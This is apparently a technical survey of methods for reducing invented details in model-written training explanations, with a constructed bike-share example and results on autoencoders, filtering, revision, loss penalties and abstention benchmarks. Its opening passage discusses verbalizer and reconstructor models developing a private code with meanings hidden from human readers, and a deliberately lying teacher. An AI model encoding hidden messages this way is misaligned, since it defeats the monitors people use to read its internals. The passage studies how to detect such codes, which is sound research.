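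The true details in a partly false description probably explain much of how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description with false claims can still help a reader choose between similar accounts if its true claims are the ones that distinguish them. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, even the lying teacher almost always quoted the snippet's last words correctly. They also trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, which covers the last token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A correct final word and a roughly correct theme may be enough to recover most of an activation.

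The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, using words with meanings that a human reader would miss. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that some models pass the reconstruction test this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording but weaker evidence against one that uses false names, because a paraphrase or translation would usually keep the names.

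### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues also identify information that the original reward misses. The reconstructor has to make a single prediction, so its best choice depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. With every activation scaled to length 1, the lowest expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that share description $z$.

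Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. These directions average to zero, so the lowest expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the description earns no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description:

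$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the copy is signal and how much is noise. The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors across many noise levels:

$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\|^2 \, d\lambda$$

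In this formula, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda = \log(a_t^2/b_t^2)$ ranges from values where the input is almost pure noise to values where it is an almost clean activation. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats higher than an uninformative description.

The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' reruns of the original method:

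| Model | Method | Assertion risk | Writing defects per description | True continuation chosen | Score for predicting the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 83.7% | 1.63 | 97.6% | 74.9 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 96.6% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 77.8% | 1.38 | 96.2% | 82.4 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 81.3% | 1.50 | 96.0% | 73.6 |
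| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 95.4% | 69.6 |

The behaviour score measures how well a reader could predict whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA lowered this score by 2 points for Qwen and 4 for Apertus. But it also lowered assertion risk by 9 to 17 points for every model, and the reader found the true continuation about as often as before.

Most assessed claims were still unsupported. Under Flow-NLA, assertion risk stayed near or below its level after supervised fine-tuning, while under the original reward it tended to rise. The new reward therefore mainly kept assertion risk from rising further, and left much of the invented detail that came from imitating the teacher. This fits the division in Zhang and Turner's results.

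The reason Flow-NLA helps is less clear. The four-direction example explains why a verbalizer would include more information, but not why that information would be true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that the runs differed in other ways, which limits how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

### Rewarding accuracy directly

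Another option is to check the descriptions against the source text and reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added to the reward the share of names, numbers and similar details found word for word in the source. Over 800 more training steps, that share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. At least in this model, the false details were not needed for reconstruction. But an exact match is a weak check, because a name can appear in the source and still be part of a false claim.

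Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whole descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B. Penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number, but mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the penalised one described an event in a "likely university setting". The constructed penalty calculation for the bike-share teacher predicted the same shift towards vagueness.

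They got a better result by adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50 of 550 iterations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear drawback was that the verbalizer less often mentioned concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

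## Improving explanations before training

A developer can intervene in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's choice of each word, a filter on the finished explanations, a rewrite of the faulty ones, or the student's loss. Early fixes usually take less work, because explanations that start out sound don't need repair. But some fixes reduce invented details partly by making explanations less specific, while contrastive decoding can make explanations more specific and add invented details.

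| Option | When to choose it | Risk of vaguer explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change the teacher's prompt | First, in every project | Moderate, if the teacher overuses "the record shows no cause" |
| Contrastive decoding | The explanations are vague, and the developer can read the teacher's token probabilities | Low, but it can favour inventions |
| Filter | The teacher can write more explanations than the student needs | High, if the filter looks only for inventions |
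| Rewrite | Records are scarce, or the faults are concentrated in one kind of record | Low if the rewriter has the evidence, high if it only has to avoid errors |
| Mask or penalise parts of the target | The faults are short and already located, and a rewrite would cost too much | Moderate, because the student gets less practice at being specific |

All bike-share figures below are constructed.

### Prompting the teacher

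Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, print the prompts they used to generate explanations for training. Their main subject is reinforcement learning for inferring the best explanation of incomplete evidence. For comparison, they also fine-tuned students on explanations written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the teacher received a claim about the climate, a list of evidence and the correct verdict, and the prompt told it to:

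- start from the claim and identify the most relevant evidence
- explain how that evidence bears on the claim
- use only the evidence provided and avoid unsupported speculation
- explain what key information is missing, if the verdict is "not enough info"
- write a concise explanation, usually three to five sentences long

The instruction about missing information is the most useful one to copy because it gives the teacher something specific to write when the evidence is insufficient. For example, "The record lists no closures and has no weather data" is much more informative than "the cause is unclear".

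Another of their prompts nearly requires citations. It gives the teacher a numbered list of sentences and the numbers of those that support a hypothesis, then instructs it to explain what each supporting sentence contributes.

Two of the climate instructions would not suit the bike-share set. Three to five sentences is too long for a record with one relevant fact, and a ban on outside knowledge would exclude the general point that closed stations reduce trips. An adapted prompt might read:

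> Explain the change in trips in one to three sentences. For facts about this day, use only the record, and name the field in parentheses after each fact. You may use general knowledge about cycling. Write "probably" before any cause that the record does not state. If nothing in the record could explain the change, write "The record shows no cause", name what is missing, and stop.

A program can check that each named field exists and contains the stated number, then delete the field names before training. It can't check how the explanation connects the facts. For example, "31 stations were closed (stations_closed) because of a strike" would pass, because the number is right and the strike has no citation to check.

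The operator should also count how often the teacher writes "The record shows no cause" for records with an obvious cause. If that happens often, the prompt has made the teacher use that sentence too readily, and the student will learn to do the same.

There is little evidence that the prompts in *CEDAR-GRPO* produce better explanations. Salimi and colleagues did not rate the explanations or compare different prompts. Two student models trained on the explanations scored about 0.4 points lower than before that training, averaged over 11 new tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the same models' scores by 5.9 and 3.8 points. These scores measure only the models' answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of supervised fine-tuning in general.

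Stronger evidence supports withholding the correct answer from the teacher. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only whether the teacher saw the answer. Showing it lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 16.2 points. Most of the drop came from explanations that stated the answer early instead of deriving it.

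Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss without discarding any examples. A developer can also screen teachers for this tendency before any training. Across eight models, a measure of the tendency from a small sample of each model's output predicted which models would have the larger penalties.

These results strengthen the case for hiding the trip count and asking the teacher to predict the direction of the change before explaining it. However, they concern mathematics and student accuracy, so they don't show that a teacher given the outcome invents more causes.

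### Contrastive decoding

A teacher model often writes phrases that would be plausible whatever the answer was. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 randomly chosen GPT-3 explanations for yes-or-no questions and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer.

Their remedy changes how the teacher picks each token. The teacher computes its probabilities twice, once with the correct answer $a^*$ in the prompt and once with a different answer $a'$. The method then picks the token $t$ with the highest score:

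$$\text{score}(t) = \log P(t \mid a^*) + \log \frac{P(t \mid a^*)}{P(t \mid a')}$$

Both probabilities also depend on the question and the explanation so far. The first term keeps the text fluent. The second term is positive for tokens that the correct answer makes more likely and zero for tokens equally likely either way.

Suppose the bike-share teacher model has written "Trips fell 40% because" and is choosing the next word. For the comparison, the operator gives it the same record, changed to show a 40% rise instead of a fall.

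| Next word | Probability, told of a fall | Probability, told of a rise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "various" | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| "31" | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| "rain" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would choose "various". The contrastive score ranks "31" above "various", as intended, but ranks "rain" above both. Rain explains a fall better than it explains a rise, so the method gives it a high score whether or not rain is in the record.

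Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They tried leaving the comparison answer blank and using a wrong answer, and had people judge 100 explanations:

| Decoding | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with a blank answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

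These are large gains for a method that needs no extra training, though agreement among the three annotators was only fair (kappa = 0.26). Even the best version failed to support the answer in more than a third of cases.

The annotators did not separately judge whether the explanations were true, and the published examples include both true and false ones. Asked whether the paper of the US Constitution would offend the animal rights group PETA, the greedy teacher wrote, incorrectly, that the Constitution protects the rights of animals. The contrastive teacher wrote that the document is on animal products, which is true because it is on parchment.

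For the question of whether a dozen pickles help ease hypertension, the contrastive teacher wrote that the recommended sodium intake is 2,400 mg a day and that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. That is only about a fifth of the daily amount, so the figures don't support the answer "no". Annotators still rated this explanation above the greedy one. Like the explanation with 22 mm of rain, it looks more informative.

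A developer who has source documents could instead compare the probabilities with and without those documents. In the bike-share example, this would favour words that depend on the record, such as "31", over words that the teacher would have guessed anyway. Wang and colleagues' questions came without source documents, so their results don't show whether this version works.

Contrastive decoding requires a second pass through the teacher for every token. It also requires the teacher's token probabilities, so it cannot be used with commercial models that return only text.

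*SCOTT* also changes how the student is trained. The teacher writes explanations for wrong answers, and the student is trained to give the matching wrong answer when it receives one of these. This is meant to make the student's answers depend on its explanations. The loss covers only the answer tokens, so the student is not trained to write the false explanations. Hendriks and colleagues found that this method gave lower accuracy than separate training on answers and explanations, by 12.7 points for a smaller student and 6.2 for a larger one.

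### What an answer filter lets through

Checking only the final answer takes little work and removes some bad targets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Distillation with Explanations from Large Language Models* that a teacher's explanations tend to match its answers even when those answers are wrong. A wrong answer therefore usually comes with an argument for the wrong conclusion, which a student should not copy.

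A right answer is weak evidence that the explanation is sound. *GRACE* (2026) labelled individual steps in models' reasoning about supplied texts. Of the explanations with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model used a remembered fact instead of the text, and the fact happened to give the right answer. Sometimes it made an error and later corrected its conclusion, but left the error in the explanation.

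*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes other ways this happens in medical questions. The false claim may be about an option that was wrong anyway. Or the developer may sample several explanations and take the majority answer, which can be right even if some of the reasoning is wrong. After student models trained on a stronger teacher's reasoning, the share of steps with factual errors rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in most types of reasoning step the audit examined.

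How much an answer filter helps depends on how often each kind of explanation reaches the right answer. Suppose 12% of explanations contain an invention, 49.5% of those end correctly, and 90% of the sound ones do. The share with an invention after filtering is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.495}{0.12 \times 0.495 + 0.88 \times 0.90} \approx 7\%$$

The share stays close to 12% if the teacher already has the answer, as in the bike-share set. Salimi and colleagues also gave their teacher the answer. They required outputs to have the right format and the known answer, and they also ran the code on coding tasks, but they did not check the explanations themselves.

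Some developers also search for explanations that work backwards from the answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) first removed explanations that were too long or ended with the wrong label. It then searched for keywords suggesting that the teacher had reasoned backwards from the label, found about 50 cases in 10,000, and asked annotators to delete or rewrite those passages. This step takes little work, but keywords catch only cases where the teacher openly mentions the label.

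*HEAL* (2026) uses a more general test, measuring how uncertain a model still is about the correct answer after each step of an explanation. A step such as "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36" removes the uncertainty all at once, without any derivation. The method ignores the last two steps, where a sudden drop is normal, ranks the explanations by how suspicious the remaining steps look, and discards the worst, for example the bottom 20%. This suits mathematics but would not help with invented rain, because the problem there is a false premise rather than a missing derivation.

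### A critic for moral reasoning

A critic trained on human ratings can check more than the answer. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used such a critic to build δ-Rules-of-Thumb, a dataset about how circumstances change moral judgements. Each entry has an action, a context that makes the action more or less acceptable, and a rationale for the change. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge.

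GPT-3 wrote the first contexts and rationales. Crowdworkers rated about 20,000 contexts, and the researchers trained a critic to predict whether a context changed the judgement in the intended direction. The critic was right on 86% of test items, but these were all items on which the three annotators had agreed, so the critic probably does worse on unclear cases.

The team then trained one student on 85,000 examples that passed the critic and another on 143,000 unfiltered examples. After further rounds in which students generated new data and the critic filtered it, the team trained a final model.

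| Share judged valid | GPT-3, the teacher | Student, unfiltered data | Student, filtered data | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts, judged by the critic | 53% | 60% | 68% | 86% |
| Contexts, judged by people | 56% | 51% | 54% | 71% |
| Rationales, judged by people | 93% | 94% | 91% | 92% |

Filtering improved the contexts by 8 percentage points as rated by the critic, but by only 3 as rated by people. A student trained on text that a critic rates highly will write more such text, so that critic's ratings are a poor measure of the result.

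Filtering did not improve the rationales, probably because the critic never scored them. They were rated 3 points lower with filtering than without it, and the final model's rationales were rated about the same as the teacher's. Rao and colleagues deliberately left rationales out of the scoring because a good context came with a good rationale over 90% of the time and the contexts had more room for improvement. The rationales were rated above 90% from the start, so they could not have gained much anyway. Still, the result suggests that a filter may not improve explanations if it scores something else.

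Some irrelevant details also survived several rounds of filtering. The researchers found "trivial contexts" among the final model's errors. These add a detail that would matter for other actions but not for the one described, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". The critic should have rejected them, because its training labels counted a context with no effect as invalid.

Rao and colleagues used a second filter to remove repetition, keeping only one of any two contexts for the same action that implied each other. With this filter, the second-round student produced 5.21 distinct valid contexts in ten attempts, compared with 4.73 without it. The bike-share operator could adapt this method to find vague explanations by deleting the figures and comparing explanations of different outcomes. If the explanations for a 40% fall and a 5% fall then imply each other, both are probably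 vague.

### Verifiers for explanations of time

In *Generic Temporal Reasoning with Differential Analysis and Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) checked several parts of each explanation separately. Their dataset, TODAY, contains short stories in which the order of two events is uncertain. A writer adds a sentence that makes one order more likely and explains why. In one story, a man has a toothache and sees a dentist. Adding that he "always met his dentist regularly" makes it more likely that he booked the appointment before the pain began.

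People wrote the first examples at an average cost of $1 each. GPT-3.5 then wrote 5,000 more, which went through four checks:

1. **Repetition.** A similarity measure removed items whose added sentence copied the story or whose explanation merely repeated the events and their order.
2. **The whole item.** A model checked that the added sentence and explanation together made the intended order more likely.
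3. **The sentence alone.** A second model repeated the test without the explanation.
4. **The explanation.** A third model judged whether the explanation was plausible.

The third check was there because a convincing explanation can hide a weak sentence. The same problem can arise when a judge model reads a fluent account of the rain before the record. An operator could have the judge list the possible causes in the record before showing it the explanation.

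The checks kept 1,475 of the 5,000 items. Annotators judged 100 items from each group, and an item counted as good only if both of its annotators approved it:

| Items | Added sentence shifts the order as intended | Explanation accounts for the shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unfiltered | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5, filtered | 80% | 67% |
| Human-written training set | 79% | 68% |

The filtered items were about as good as the human-written training set, but a third of the explanations still failed. This was also the smaller of the two improvements. Part of the reason may be that the explanation check used the GPT-3.5 explanations that differed most from the human one as negative examples, and such explanations are not necessarily bad.

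Feng and colleagues then trained student models with one check removed at a time. Average accuracy on three tests was 73.5% with all the checks, 72.8% without the explanation check and 70.4% without the check on the sentence alone. Each check improved accuracy even though it reduced the amount of training data. The repetition check is the easiest to copy, and it catches one common kind of vague explanation before any model evaluates it.

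### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 12% of the 10,000 bike-share explanations contain an invention. A filter catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | With an invention | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Discarded | 960 | 880 | 1,840 |
| Kept | 240 | 7,920 | 8,160 |

The filter discards 18.4% of the set, and nearly half of what it discards is sound. Of the explanations it keeps, 2.9% still contain an invention. With a starting rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the remaining rate is

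$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)c} = \frac{0.12 \times 0.2}{0.12 \times 0.2 + 0.88 \times 0.9} \approx 2.9\%$$

A stricter filter leaves fewer invented details but discards more sound explanations. At the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol, 1.1% of the explanations it kept would contain an invented detail. It would discard about 37% of the set, and more than two thirds of the discarded explanations would be sound.

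The average also hides where the inventions remain. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of the records show no cause, and that the teacher invents rain in 50% of those and 2.5% of the others. The same filter then gives:

| Records | Kept | Inventions before | Inventions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible cause | 1,100 of 2,000 | 50% | 18.2% |
| Visible cause | 7,060 of 8,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The student would still be trained on an invented cause in almost one in five of the records where it most needs to learn to write "The record shows no cause". Those records would also fall from 20% of the training set to 13.5%. Asking the teacher again with the same prompt would replace the missing examples, but the new ones would have the same faults at the same rate. The operator should change the prompt for these records or have a person write a few hundred of the explanations.

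Filtering only for inventions also makes the set vaguer. Suppose 3,000 of the 8,800 explanations without inventions are vague. The vague ones contain almost nothing that a detector could flag, so the 880 false alarms are all specific explanations. Removing everything the detector flags then raises the vague share from 30% to about 37%.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) found a similar effect in student models. It compared ways of filtering and rewriting fine-tuning data, and tested the students on biographies and other factual writing. Stricter filtering raised the share of claims that were supported, but the students made fewer supported claims in total and refused to answer much more often. Rewriting the data with evidence kept more supported claims, but also more unsupported ones.

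A filter for inventions therefore needs a second test for vagueness. One option is the evidence coverage score that Salimi and colleagues used as a reward. A judge model lists the details in the input and counts how many the explanation connects to its conclusion. In one of their examples, explanations from three stages of training all reached the right answer, but the first connected none of the three details, the second connected two and the third connected all three. The bike-share operator could require at least one connected detail whenever the record contains a visible cause. Requiring every detail would encourage explanations that include irrelevant ones.

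### Critique and revision

Rewriting keeps the record in the training set and changes only its explanation. The simplest rewrite deletes faulty claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes incorrect claims from each document and merges the rest into a new training text. Deletion works well for irrelevant details, such as the sentence about unlocking bikes by phone, which can be removed without any other change. But when an invented claim is the only reason given, deleting it leaves no explanation. For example, removing the rain from the invented explanation leaves only "Trips fell 40%".

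The teacher can write a replacement instead. Hendriks and colleagues had the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 explain the answers to commonsense questions. The model wrote an explanation from the question and the correct answer, criticised it, then used the criticism to revise it. It often exaggerated the faults in its critiques, and the revised explanations were longer.

The researchers trained students on the original and the revised explanations. They asked 117 people to rate the students' explanations on a five-point scale, using only questions the students had answered correctly.

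| Effect of training on revised explanations | Result |
|---|---|
| Average quality rating | About 0.18 points higher |
| Accuracy, student with 770 million parameters | 2.2 points lower |
| Accuracy, student with 220 million parameters | No significant change |

The clearest improvement was in contrastiveness, or how well an explanation showed why one answer was right and another wasn't. Contrastiveness is close to the opposite of vagueness, so this improvement suggests that revision can make explanations more specific. Ratings for completeness also rose, though less clearly. The overall gain was small, and Hendriks and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations may have confused the students and reduced their accuracy.

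The study did not count inventions. A teacher told to find fault and then improve the text will usually add something, and without a source document it can only add what it remembers or makes up. The bike-share operator should therefore give the critic more to work with than the word "critique":

1. A judge model marks the exact words that the record does not support, and separately notes whether the explanation is vague.
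2. The teacher receives the record, the explanation and those notes. It may change only the marked words, unless the explanation is vague.
3. If the record contains no reason, the teacher must write that and name what is missing.
4. A different judge model checks the new version against the record, and a person reads a sample.

Under these rules, the invented explanation should come out similar to the sound one, because the teacher has to replace the invented rain and the closed stations are the only cause in the record. Rewriting costs more per item than filtering, but only the flagged explanations need it. It is most worthwhile for records without a visible cause, where filtering would remove almost half the examples. A teacher asked to correct a sound explanation that was wrongly flagged may make it worse, so the operator should allow the teacher to return the text unchanged.

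### Changing the loss on risky spans

A developer can also leave the text alone and change what the student learns from it. The simplest way is masking, which drops selected tokens from the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in a faulty claim and 1 for the rest. If the operator masks "heavy rain" and the sentence about the weather report, training no longer makes the student more likely to write those words. But the student still learns to write "Trips fell 40% because of" without learning from this example how to continue. The masked words also stay in the context for later tokens. If an unmasked sentence followed, such as "Riders stayed dry by taking the bus", the student would learn to write it after the claim about rain.

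Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, go further and penalise the student for being too confident about doubtful facts. Their training data, like the bike-share set, came from a model: DeepSeek-V3 had written the responses. The researchers at Tencent split each response into small facts and gave each sentence a risk score $r$ from 0 (well supported) to 1. A sentence that depends on an earlier, riskier one takes on the higher score. The total loss is

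$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}} \sum_{t} \alpha_t \left(-\log(1 - p_t)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. In the second, $p_t$ is the probability the student assigns to the target token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in factual claims, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as $p_t$ approaches 1. It moves probability from the target token to the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the student already assigns them, so it doesn't require a correct replacement.

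The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score $r$ if the target token is the student's most probable token and would remain so after its probability was reduced to $(1-r)p_t$. Otherwise, the weight is zero. Suppose the student gives "22" a probability of 0.8 and the next most probable token 0.1. At a risk of 0.5, "22" would fall to 0.4 and the other token would rise to 0.3, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, "22" would fall to 0.16 and the other token would rise to 0.42, so the penalty does not apply.

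Under this rule, the penalty never applies to a claim with the highest risk score, because a risk of 1 would shrink the target's probability to zero and any rival would overtake it. The method therefore suits facts that are somewhat doubtful. An operator who labels claims only as "invented" or "not invented" would get nothing from the penalty, and would do better to mask or rewrite the invented claims.

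Xu and colleagues compared *PRISM* with ordinary fine-tuning on three models. The factual score averages one test of whether a source supports the text and two question-answering tests. The general score covers knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Model | Factual, ordinary | Factual, *PRISM* | General, ordinary | General, *PRISM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
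| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 48.0 |

Both scores rose for every model, but the gains were modest and the results seem quite noisy. On Qwen3-4B, the best penalty strength was $\lambda = 0.1$. A weaker penalty (0.01) and a stronger one (0.5) both gave lower factual scores than ordinary fine-tuning. The instruction-following score was 53 at 0.01, 63 at 0.1 and 52 at 0.5, which is hard to explain as a smooth trade-off. With masking but no reallocation of probability, the method scored 73.8 on facts, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

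None of these tests measured how specific the students' writing was. Lowering confidence in doubtful names and numbers could make a student choose a different name, a vaguer phrase or a better-supported fact, and no term in the loss rewards choosing the better-supported fact. The method also requires a risk score for every sentence, so the developer must already have done the work of finding the faults. Once the operator has a list of faulty spans in the bike-share set, rewriting them is usually better, because a rewritten target shows the student what to write instead. Masking makes more sense for a much larger dataset, or when nobody knows the correct text.

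## Testing the trained student

The operator has to test the student's own explanations, because an audit of the training data can't show what the student learned from it. The student may drop some of the teacher's errors, or it may keep inventing causes even after the operator has removed every visible example from the data. All bike-share records and figures below are constructed.

### Four training sets

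The operator trains four copies of the same starting model and changes only the training set:

| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Raw | All 10,000 explanations |
| Filtered | The 8,160 explanations that passed the filter |
| Random subset | 8,160 explanations drawn at random from the raw set |
| Answers only | 10,000 short labels, such as "station closures" or "no cause shown" |

The most important comparison is between the filtered set and the random subset. They are the same size, so a difference between the two students should come from what the filter removed. Comparing the raw set with the random subset shows the effect of 1,840 more examples of the same quality. Without the random subset, if the filtered student did worse than the raw one, an operator couldn't tell whether the filter had removed useful explanations or just left too few.

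Comparing the student trained on raw explanations with the one trained on answers alone shows whether the explanations improve the labels. The operator can also ask the answers-only student to explain a record. If it gives rain as the cause as often as the raw student does, the starting model probably had this tendency already. The operator should also give the starting model this test, because training on short labels may change how a model explains.

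The filter cut the records with no visible cause from 2,000 to 1,100, but a simple random draw would include about 1,630 of them. For the random subset, the operator should draw 1,100 of these records and 7,060 of the others, so that both sets have the same mix.

If the students copied their targets' rates exactly, the raw student would invent details in 12% of explanations and the filtered one in 2.9%. If the filtered student instead invented details in 8%, the detector may have missed some in the training data, or the starting model may invent them anyway. Two training runs on the same data can also differ by chance, so each dataset needs several runs.

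Kaplan and colleagues used part of this design when they left unfamiliar facts out of training and found that the model no longer forgot old ones. Leaving those facts out also halved the training set, so training on a random half of the full set would have been a useful extra control.

### Paired records with and without the cause

The main test uses pairs of records that the student has not seen. One record in each pair contains the cause, and the other is the same record with the cause removed. (OpenAI removed information in a similar way in its test with deleted charts.) A good student names the cause in the first record and says that it is missing from the second.

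| Student | 31 of 80 stations closed | Closures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "31 of 80 stations were closed, which probably explains much of the fall." Pass | "The record shows no cause. It lists no closures and has no weather data." Pass |
| Always hedges | "The record shows no cause." Fail | "The record shows no cause." Pass |
| Always gives a cause | "31 of 80 stations were closed, which probably explains much of the fall." Pass | "Heavy rain kept riders at home." Fail |

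The student that always hedges and the one that always gives a cause both score 50% overall, though they have opposite faults. The operator should therefore report the score on each half of the test separately, along with the share of pairs in which the student got both right. A student that always blames "various external factors" fails both halves.

The operator has to decide what "removed" means. Setting the number of closed stations to zero makes the record look like others in the training set. Deleting the field leaves the record with no information about closures, so a student that writes "all stations were open" has invented a fact. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) call a similar error premise denial in *DeclineCraft*. They asked models about items added to the video game Minecraft after the models' documents were written. One model replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized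 item" and would give no protection, when it should have said that it lacked the information.

A removed cause may also be recoverable from the rest of the record. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 puzzles in which a solver works out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They made two altered versions of each puzzle, one missing a random example and the other missing the example that most questions seemed to need. They told three models to answer "N/A" when the examples were insufficient. The deletions led GPT-5.4 to abstain in none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash in 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they didn't track whether the missing example mattered.

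But some of the answers were right. Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after an example that Gemini had judged necessary was removed. The published puzzle may have been in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may have worked out the missing word from related words. The bike-share operator has more control, but a list of trips by station would still reveal the closures if it showed zero trips at 31 stations. A person should try to recover the cause from a sample of the altered records before any student receives them.

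### How training changed abstention in published tests

Several benchmarks measure whether models abstain when the evidence is insufficient. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. For some mathematics and science questions, it includes both the original and a copy without the information before the final question, much like the paired records above.

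Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open series of models, after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning increased abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it when the context lacked a key detail, which is the case most like a bike-share record that gives no cause. They suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. Training for reasoning hurt abstention more, with two reasoning models abstaining 24% less on average than the models they were built from.

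Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether adding unanswerable mathematics problems to reinforcement learning teaches models to refuse them. They used one model to make problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number, and trained other models on a mix that included these problems. Ordinary training reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable problems from 30% to 8%. When 10% of the training data was unanswerable, the model refused 85% of the time. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was then 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training.

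The same change raised refusals on unanswerable factual questions from 9% to 99%. This is weak evidence of generalization because the researchers included no answerable factual questions, so a model that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored 100%. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved with 10% unanswerable problems and needed about 30%. A small bike-share student may therefore need a larger share of records without a cause than the 13.5% left after filtering, though supervised fine-tuning could behave differently.

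*DeclineCraft* measures both halves, with 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other teams had fine-tuned to abstain:

| Model | Correctly abstains | Attempts answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% (35.7% before fine-tuning) | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% (57.0% before fine-tuning) | 42.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |
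| Abstain-R1's starting model, with the same prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |

The Trust-Align models look much better on unanswerable questions, but they declined more than half of the answerable ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because their developers trained them to answer only from supplied documents, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 shows why all four bike-share students need the same prompt. It started from the same model as Trust-Align 3B, and its special prompt alone raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%, while fine-tuning added only 12 points more.

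Students can learn to abstain better without giving fewer correct answers. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained students on a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The students abstained correctly on 71.6% and 73.0% of those questions and beat their strong teacher on both abstention and answer accuracy. About 27% and 50% of their training questions were unanswerable. Using a larger student is a less reliable way to improve abstention. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between model size and correct abstention, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that neither scale nor standard training automatically produces reliable abstention.

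### Known facts and unfamiliar inputs

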